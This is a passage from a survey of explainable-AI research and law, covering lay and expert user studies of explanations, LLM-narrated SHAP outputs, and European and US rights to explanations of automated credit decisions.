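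Participants opened the documents far more often than people usually open links. Nearly two-thirds (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so a written explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading. People who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less.

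Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence lets people examine an explanation critically. Participants' comments support this, since several noticed that an explanation did not match the document it cited. But every participant had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the documents made. Participants also received a fixed payment, so they lost no money by choosing more research. Someone who declined an incorrect verdict may have found the error or only been unsure, and participants also declined more than a quarter of the correct verdicts.

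Participants could not see who had published the documents, so they looked for other signs of quality. Some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, so a misleading document full of figures might have persuaded them. The certainty percentages also influenced participants, who used 62.6% of the verdicts given with more than 50% certainty and 46.5% of the others, although the researchers had selected the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct.

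### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A document gives evidence about the world, whereas feature attributions and counterfactuals describe the model. Lay users often understand what these explanations show but draw conclusions from them that do not follow.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant, Alex, who had asked for a higher credit card limit and received a score of 31. The participants studied a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score would change if a single feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, the researchers asked which features mattered most, whether a given feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature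 increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions.

The participants rarely said that an explanation didn't contain the answer. Four used the attribution to work out what would happen if a feature increased, and one of them reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and need to go up. The refused loan from earlier shows why this is wrong. Income and missed payments both had negative contributions, but a higher income would raise the score and another missed payment would lower it. Seven participants also assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.

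All nine applied Alex's ICE curves to other applicants, which can lead to large errors when features interact. Suppose again that the bank deducts an extra 10 points from anyone with an income under 40 and at least one missed payment. For an applicant with a missed payment, raising income from 35 to 40 would add 14 points, 4 for the income and 10 because the penalty no longer applies. For an applicant with no missed payments, the same raise would add only 4.

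Giving participants more explanations did not solve the problem. When they saw all three together, many relied on the one they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told participants why their earlier inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question. It works out what the user wants to know and compares this with a stored description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot says why and then shows one that can. Conventional software calculates the explanations, so the language model only interprets the question and words the reply.

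The chatbot study had 316 participants, each of whom saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group had no chatbot, one had a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and one had the full version. Participants practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct response was that the question could not be answered from the explanation.

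| Support during practice | Unanswerable questions recognised, attribution | Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also improved people's results on the answerable questions, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions, so it seems unlikely that they reached these scores by learning to choose "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure. Part of the gain may have come from extra practice, because people with the full chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and those without a chatbot spent about 10. Even with the chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The study also tested whether people understood the limits of an explanation, not whether they could recognise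 a wrong output.

### Explanations rewritten in plain language

Since charts and tables of contributions are easy to misread, some developers use language models to turn them into prose. The danger is that the model will change the content along with the wording. *Who Are You Explaining To?* describes a system called XstrAI that tries to prevent this. It explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists in four steps:

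1. Conventional software calculates the SHAP attribution of one prediction. The system stores it in a fixed record called an ExplanationCard, along with the prediction, the person's data and rules about what the text may not claim. All three audiences' versions start from the same card.
2. A language model called the Framer plans the text for one audience, including the order of the features, the tone and the necessary cautions.
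3. A second language model, the Narrator, writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A third, the Reviewer, compares the text with the card. It looks for invented facts, reversed contributions, causal claims, medical advice and unsuitable language, and can send the text back for revision up to twice.

The card keeps the numbers fixed, but the text can still misrepresent them. In one stroke case, the Narrator's version for the patient listed all the main features as reasons for a positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had counted against it. The Reviewer flagged this error for correction, but it is also a language model and may miss others.

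Some information is lost even when the system works as intended. The patient versions left out all the feature values. When another language model tried to recover the direction of each feature's contribution from the text, it succeeded for about 70% of features in the patient versions and practically all of them in the clinician versions. The patient versions may have described the remaining features vaguely rather than wrongly. But a simpler system, which used a single prompt to request a text suited to patients, scored 99%, so a text for patients can keep the direction of contributions clear.

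The patient versions also changed the order of the features. Features that a patient could act on, such as body mass index, moved up by an average of 0.62 places, and the others, such as age, moved down by 0.31. This is meant to be helpful, but a reader who takes the first feature to be the most important will misunderstand the model. The reader may also conclude that losing weight would reduce the risk of a stroke, which a SHAP attribution cannot show. A standard readability formula put the patient texts at the level of the last year of an American high school, so the language was not especially plain.

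Only five lay people assessed the patient versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.2 for understanding the factors behind the prediction and 3.0 for increased trust in the system. Nobody tested whether they had understood the factors correctly.

A larger experiment has the same gap. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts explaining AI predictions, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once beside a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The results were similar among the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check, and in an earlier study of 63 people that used texts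 by an older model. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have produced either real understanding or an "illusion" of it. Participants whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, but this would be true whether or not the understanding was real.

The texts also did more than explain the charts, because GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include relevant improvements in accuracy where the information was available. For example, the text beside the circuit board said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which the chart did not show. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from evidence that the system worked rather than from a better understanding of the explanation.

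Favourable ratings from lay users are also weak evidence of quality because the people who know least about a model may well be the least likely to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave the same kinds of explanation to ten novices and ten machine learning experts. The novices tended to rate them more highly, while the experts were more critical of their detail and completeness. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

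## What should a person be told when an automated decision goes against them?

A refusal of credit stands until somebody changes it, whereas a lay user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ignore it. An explanation is therefore more useful to a refused applicant if it helps them get a different decision. The leading European case on what companies must explain to such a person began with a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

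### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances too weak for the monthly payment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court and argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more.

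The agency lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Some of its information also seemed to be false, because the score it disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, while the phone operator had received an assessment bad enough to justify a refusal. The city authorities in Vienna still declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already explained enough. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

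The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK's first victory. The dispute was about people's right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words meaning "useful" for "meaningful", while the English and German words can refer both to how easy the information is to understand and to its value. It treated these meanings as complementary.

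The judges then reasoned that people cannot effectively use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court concluded that they have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency had produced two different results for CK, it had to explain the difference.

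The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. According to the Court, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. At a minimum, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The bank's rule in the loan example has two features and fits on one line, so stating it may well be the clearest explanation, but this approach would fail for a model that adds up several hundred decision trees.

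The Court suggested that the Viennese judges could accept as adequate a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK to what extent changing the data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to disclose much more: the data, the formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let CK check this, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. Such a list could reveal other people's data as well as the agency's method. The Court of Justice ruled that a company with such concerns must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk.

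### The SCHUFA judgments

CK knew that a credit assessment had caused the refusal. Applicants often do not know this, because one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to meet their obligations by comparing them with groups of people who had similar data in the past. According to Hubrig's commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

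The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. But customers still had to prove that the bank had relied heavily on the score.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about this problem. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed on about him over the previous year, with risk ratings for several types of data, such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. The stated probabilities that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why in its letter. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to give him the weights of the most influential criteria and to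 explain how meaningful his particular score was.

SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases. The Federal Court set aside the orders against it but sent the cases back to Dresden, so the wins are not final. The claimants must reword two requests that the judges found too vague. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, points out that the written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

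The appeals succeeded mainly because the Dresden court had treated it as irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants. The Federal Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the calculation only if another company relies mainly on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This may rule out explanations of the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person concerned and never passes on.

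But the judges made the necessary link much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants. Banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but this did not persuade the Federal Court, because the duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

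Once the right applies, a list of data types with ratings from "++" to "–" is not enough. According to Pfitzer's account of the reasons, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and obvious puzzles such as the gap between 2.13% and 22.43%. It does not have to disclose the full formula, but it cannot refuse to explain merely by calling its method a trade secret. If it has a genuine secret to protect, a court or authority must weigh that interest against the claimant's.

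Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can examine the calculation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. This is a strong objection, because although someone planning to apply for a mortgage can ask for a copy of their data and may find a false entry, they have no general right under this ruling to learn how much it affects their score.

### The newer rights and when they apply

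A new German provision appears to close much of that gap. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the German parliament's legal affairs committee, contains the text of section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. On request, anyone who creates such a score must disclose:

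- the personal data and criteria used
- the weights of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most
- how meaningful the particular score is
- the scores created and who received them

The text does not require the person to have suffered any harm. It also gives people the right to contest a decision based on the score, state their view and have a human decide. Section 37a could still cause disputes over wording, because it uses two expressions, "most strongly" and "meaningfulness", that the Federal Court found too vague in the Dresden judgment. People who sue may have to state what they want more precisely than a parliament has to write a law.

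Section 37a also bars credit scores from using a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of their bank account. The data a score does use must be shown to be relevant by a recognised statistical method. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, calls section 37a the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany.

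The committee attached section 37a to a law that implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules also apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18 of the directive, if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The lender has the duty to explain, so the applicant does not have to establish which company's score was decisive.

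Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), adds a broader right. A person can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it can help someone refused a loan by an officer who consulted an AI-generated score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

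The start date for Article 86 is uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but that page predates the AI Omnibus, an amending law that the law firm Reed Smith says has been in force since 27 July 2026. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the organisations that supply and use them. For the systems in Annex III, these rules and duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so on paper it already applies. But a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. The postponed duties also include telling people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, and people who don't know this are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

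American lenders have a much older duty to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, whether a person or a model made the decision. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For instance, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short".

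The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. In the loan example, comparison with all applicants gives −8 for income and −6 for the missed payment, so income comes first. Suppose that people who only just passed have an average income of 37 and an average of 0.8 missed payments, which gives a score of 60. Comparison with them gives −1.6 for income and −2.4 for the missed payment, so the missed payment comes first. Both factors would appear in the notice either way, but if there were thirty factors, the choice of comparison could determine whether the applicant is told about a particular one.

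In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that lenders must give specific reasons even if complex algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. The circular interpreted existing law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so the basic duty to give reasons would remain if the circular were withdrawn.

| Source of the right | Who must explain | What they must explain | Applies from |
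|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a credit bureau whose score is decisive | Procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| German section 37a | Whoever creates the score | Data, criteria, main weights, meaningfulness and recipients | 20 November 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | The credit assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
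| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation that made the decision | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, uncertain in practice before 2 December 2027 |
| US credit law | Lender | Specific principal reasons | 1970s |

### Recourse and contestation

A refused applicant may want to know how to get approval next time, which researchers call recourse, or to show that the refusal was wrong, which is contestation. An explanation that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for the other.

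The counterfactual about income works well for recourse, because the applicant knows that they need 5,000 euros more a year and can decide whether that is realistic. Its main weakness is that the bank may change the rule before the applicant reaches that income. Suppose the applicant's income reaches 40,000 euros after two years, but the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold from 60 to 64. Although nothing in the original explanation was false, the applicant scores 60 and is refused again, because the required income is now 45,000 euros.

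Credit bureaus change their models. According to Hubrig, the four SCHUFA cases concerned letters from 2023 and a scoring model that SCHUFA has been replacing since spring 2026. A claimant who receives an explanation of their 2023 score may find it useful in a claim about a past refusal but learn little about how to improve their current score. Any explanation intended for recourse should therefore state how long the lender will honor it.

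Contesting a decision means challenging one that has already been made. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone with a similar name. The applicant's correct score is 68, well above the threshold, so the bank should have approved the loan. Even with the false record, an income of 40,000 euros would have led to approval. An applicant told only this will probably conclude that they earn too little. They might spend a year working towards a higher salary and then get the loan, while the false record continues to damage their applications elsewhere.

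A plain American notice could serve this applicant better than the counterfactual. It would list "missed payment" among the reasons, without the number of points deducted, and a person who had never missed a payment would see at once that something was wrong. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

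European law also treats the accuracy of the data separately from the explanation. In CK's case, the Court of Justice based the right to check one's data on the GDPR's general right of access, which supports the right to have errors corrected. A company could therefore explain its procedure well without revealing that it had used someone else's payment record. A refused applicant should ask for both the explanation and a copy of the data.

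Section 37a offers some protection before the score is calculated. A credit bureau may count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, such as a court judgment or the debtor's express acknowledgement. It may also count a debt after at least two written reminders and a warning that a credit bureau may take the debt into account, provided the debtor has not objected. These conditions help people who disagree with a real creditor, but they help less when a bureau has confused two people, because the reminders will have gone to the person who owed the money.

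False data are only one possible ground for a challenge.

| What may be wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The missed payment belongs to someone else | A copy of the record |
| The calculation | The bank's software deducted the 12 points twice | The rule, the inputs and the score together |
| The criteria | The score depends on the applicant's address | A complete list of criteria |
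| The support for the rule | Missed payments predict default much less well than the deduction of 12 points implies | Repayment data for many borrowers |

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to help people contest decisions, and the Court of Justice's suggestion to the Viennese judges gives that idea some legal support. In the loan example, the statement "With no missed payment, you would have been approved" points to the error without disclosing the formula.

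But a system designed for recourse would probably leave this statement out, because its developer has good reason to offer only changes that the applicant can still make. To help people contest a decision, the developer should also include the fixed entries on their record, because a false entry may be the reason for the refusal.

A bank could solve the problem in this example by sending two separate statements. In the first, it would tell the applicant that its records contain one missed payment, name the lender and the date, explain that the application would have succeeded without that entry, and describe how to correct the record. In the second, it would explain that, if the record is right, an income of 40,000 euros would be enough under the current rule. This is harder with a large model, because there may be many entries to test and some may matter only in combination. How well a few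 counterfactuals can represent such a model is a separate mathematical question.

Even a complete set of counterfactuals about the applicant's record may hide an objectionable criterion. Suppose the bank deducts 10 points from people who live in a certain district. A resident with an income of 35,000 euros and no missed payments scores 58, and the bank refuses the loan. It could truthfully say that an income of 37,500 euros would have led to approval, without mentioning the district. German law now prohibits address data in such a score, but the applicant would have no reason to suspect that the bank had used any unless it listed all its criteria.

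Counterfactuals are therefore a good way to show a person which entries to check, as long as they cover the entries that could be wrong, but they do little to show whether the rule should be applied at all.

### Justification and access to evidence

An applicant who accepts that the record is accurate can still ask why one missed payment should take 12 points off their score. The bank then has to justify the rule with evidence, such as how often similar borrowers with and without a missed payment failed to repay. Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a justifiable model without understanding it. That applies here, although a refused applicant has more reason than most to ask for the justification.

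Under the GDPR, German claimants cannot demand this evidence as part of their explanation. Pfitzer reports that the Federal Court saw no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. Section 37a goes further by requiring the bureau to explain how meaningful the particular score is and to use only demonstrably relevant data. If a bureau tells someone that their score indicates a 20% risk of default, it might explain how meaningful this is by stating how many people with that score actually defaulted and how much the figure varies between groups. The text of section 37a does not specify whether the bureau must provide this kind of detail or can give a general assurance about the model instead.

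Anyone who wants to replace explanation with justification still needs a faithful account of which rule the system applied and which data it used. A bank might have excellent evidence that missed payments predict default, but that evidence would not show that this applicant missed one. It would also be irrelevant if the software had refused the loan for another reason.

Direct access to evidence can expose errors that an explanation hides. CK had reason to doubt the agency because "very good" credit standing did not fit a refusal over 10 euros a month. Without such a contradiction, a person is unlikely to notice that a plausible explanation is false. With the expert's longer list, somebody could have recalculated the score and checked the agency's account against it. Few applicants could do this themselves, but a court's expert, a data protection authority or a consumer organisation could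 do it for them.

Full disclosure to every applicant might expose other people's data, help competitors copy the model and hide the one relevant entry among pages of figures. The Court of Justice's procedure avoids much of this by giving a short explanation to the applicant and the confidential material to a court or authority. But it only helps if someone starts a dispute, and CK's dispute over a contract worth 120 euros a year took years. An authority that examined a sample of refusals on its own initiative could find errors that no single applicant would consider worth a lawsuit.

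### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Companies and courts may have a different reason to explain unfavourable decisions, which is to make people more likely to accept them. A November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports an experiment by academics at University College Dublin's Smurfit School of Business and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

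On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached the recommendation. The researchers attributed much of the effect to people feeling fairly treated. Respect was the strongest factor and accounted for 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

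Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations show that a court respects people's need to understand the decision. Understanding the decision may also spare someone who lost fairly a costly and hopeless appeal. But the results do not show that people became better at choosing when to appeal, because the reported figures are averages for unfavourable rulings and do not separate sound rulings from mistaken ones.

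The small difference between the two explanations' effects is concerning. A general description of how an AI system works cannot reveal an error in one person's case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the explanation of the recommendation itself. Most of the reduction therefore seems not to have depended on information about whether the ruling was right. If a company in CK's position found the same effect among its customers, it could reduce complaints by politely describing its technology, without correcting any false records.

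An imagined ruling is also an imperfect substitute for a real one. Participants had no money or liberty at stake and knew only what the researchers told them about the case. A real litigant may know that a document is false, and might therefore appeal however respectful the explanation is. To test this, researchers could tell participants the facts of their own case, place a false entry in half of the rulings, and measure how often people given each kind of explanation find the error and appeal.

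## Does explaining a recommendation improve an expert's decision?

A domain expert can often decide a case without the system. An explanation is therefore useful only if it leads to a better decision than the expert would have made alone or after seeing just the recommendation. Trials with doctors suggest that explanations often add little and may not protect doctors from a wrong recommendation.

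### What experts bring to a decision

Experts can check an output against their own knowledge. A dermatologist knows what a melanoma usually looks like and can examine the patient, while the software may have only a photograph and a few entries from the record. The dermatologist is also responsible for the decision and may have to defend it to a patient, a colleague or a court. To defend it, they need reasons in the terms of their field, such as an irregular border, rather than the weights of several thousand pixels. Experts are short of time, so they will probably skip an explanation that takes longer to read than the case takes to decide.

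Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, drew on psychological research showing that experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A typical explanation of a recommendation gives only the evidence in its favour, so it doesn't help experts look for evidence against it.

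### Two designs for one diagnosis

Miller calls the usual design "recommendation-driven" and proposes a "hypothesis-driven" alternative, also called evaluative AI. Miller illustrates it with a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories.

In a recommendation-driven system, the diagnosis might go like this:

1. The software analyses the image and the patient's details and selects the most likely category, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer).
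2. It displays this diagnosis with reasons: the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds.
3. If the dermatologist asks about melanoma, it explains why basal cell carcinoma is more likely.
4. The dermatologist accepts or rejects the diagnosis.

In an evaluative system, the same case would go differently:

1. The software rules out four unlikely categories and leaves melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). It does not recommend any of them.
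2. The dermatologist chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The software displays the same four signs in its favour, but also the evidence against it: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour.
4. The dermatologist examines the other two options in the same way and makes a diagnosis.

A dermatologist using the first system might never consider the itching or the change of colour. They also have to judge both the lesion and the software's reasoning about it, whereas with the second system they can concentrate on the lesion.

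However, the evaluative system still depends on its model. If the software wrongly rules out melanoma at the start, the dermatologist gets no more warning than they would from a wrong recommendation. Miller also acknowledges that the design is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The design is meant for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the expert has time to explore. Recommendations may still be better for decisions made in large numbers.

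Few working versions of evaluative AI exist. *Visual Evaluative AI* describes one, a 2024 tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose calculating a ranking of the options from the arguments on each side. In their simplified example of a patient with a fever and a cough, antiviral drugs and antibiotics each score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. They regard such a ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a busy doctor may well treat the top option as a recommendation.

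### Doctors and a biased model

The best-known trial of explanations with doctors, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. According to Physician's Weekly, 457 clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing hospital patients' acute respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive image explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

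*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that predictions and explanations from the standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their starting level. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, even though some of them should have aroused suspicion. For example, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan) describes a model that focused on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

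Developers, by contrast, could use LIME to discover that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting". A developer inspects a model to find its faults, whereas a clinician is trying to diagnose a patient and may barely examine the model's reasoning. The trial used case descriptions, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or less careful on a busy ward.

Later evidence also suggests that explanations add little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a map of the image areas that influenced it. The 0.8-point gain with the map could be due to chance. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 118 people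 preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds, but they were not medical experts.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result among clinicians who treat patients remotely. But the researchers included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Under those conditions, anything that persuades a clinician to accept the advice, even an empty explanation, will improve accuracy.

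Good trials with professionals are rare, partly because doctors have little time for them. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare applications from a search in May 2024. They excluded 84 papers that had no evaluation with users and another 18 whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who assessed predictions of breast cancer.

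### Reasons a doctor would give a colleague

If doctors have to justify their decisions, one test of an explanation is whether they would repeat it to another doctor. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, put this question to eight physicians from two epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten reports of real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. For each patient, they chose between an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure (one with psychological causes), and wrote down their own reasons. They then rated three short arguments for the AI's diagnosis:

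- An attribution argument named two features that supported the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual argument described which features would have led to each of the other diagnoses.
- An exclusion argument gave reasons for ruling the other diagnoses out.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible, but most would not use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same form of argument for every case, whether the case was simple or ambiguous.

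The experts' own reasons were surprisingly similar in form to the AI's. They often listed symptoms or ruled out other diagnoses, even though they gave low ratings to the AI's arguments that ruled out diagnoses. They also often described a case as typical of a condition, sometimes alongside the other two kinds of reason. None of the AI's arguments described a case as typical, but similar past cases might provide that kind of reason.

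Liedeker and colleagues did not test whether the arguments improved decisions, and the cases left little room for improvement. All eight physicians gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and everyone who answered was correct in the other two.

The explanations were also not fully faithful to the model. LIME identified the two features that mattered most to the model, but the researchers replaced any that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis. This makes an explanation sound more like a doctor's reasoning, but it would also hide faults like the one in Jabbour's biased model. If a model relied on bone density to diagnose pneumonia, the explanation would instead cite a feature the experts had listed, such as a cough.

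### Evidence without a recommendation

Most experiments on evaluative AI have not involved professionals making decisions in their own field. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that showing people evidence for and against each option led to more accurate decisions than giving them a recommendation. This approach also reduced reliance on the AI, though people rejected correct outputs slightly more often.

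*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on a legal task with 450 lay users in Germany. Participants reviewed 12 social media posts and had to report the two illegal ones under the correct provision of German law. One group had no AI, another received a recommended provision with a short reason, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each participant with AI, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

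| | Recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The advantage of 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong is large, and more impressive because the evaluative version was also slanted and gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments. The benefit was greatest when the AI's error was plausible, such as confusing hate speech with incitement, and smaller when the suggested law was plainly irrelevant. When the AI was right, the evaluative group was slower, but the evidence was borderline. The group was also 4.7 percentage points less accurate, which could be due to chance.

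Which design is better overall depends on how often the system is right. If the percentages in the table held at any level of accuracy, the two designs would produce the same share of correct reports when the system was right about 86% of the time. At 70% accuracy, 80% of reports would be correct with the evaluative design and 74% with the recommendation. At 95% accuracy, 82% would be correct with the evaluative design and 85% with the recommendation. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably change how much they relied on a system as they learned how accurate it was. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, although a doctor may accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer.

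Participants also had to write reasons for their reports. Independent assessors found no reliable difference in the quality of these reasons between the three groups. The evaluative design therefore helped people choose the right law but didn't help them argue for it, and experts often have to do both.

### Equal accuracy and different errors

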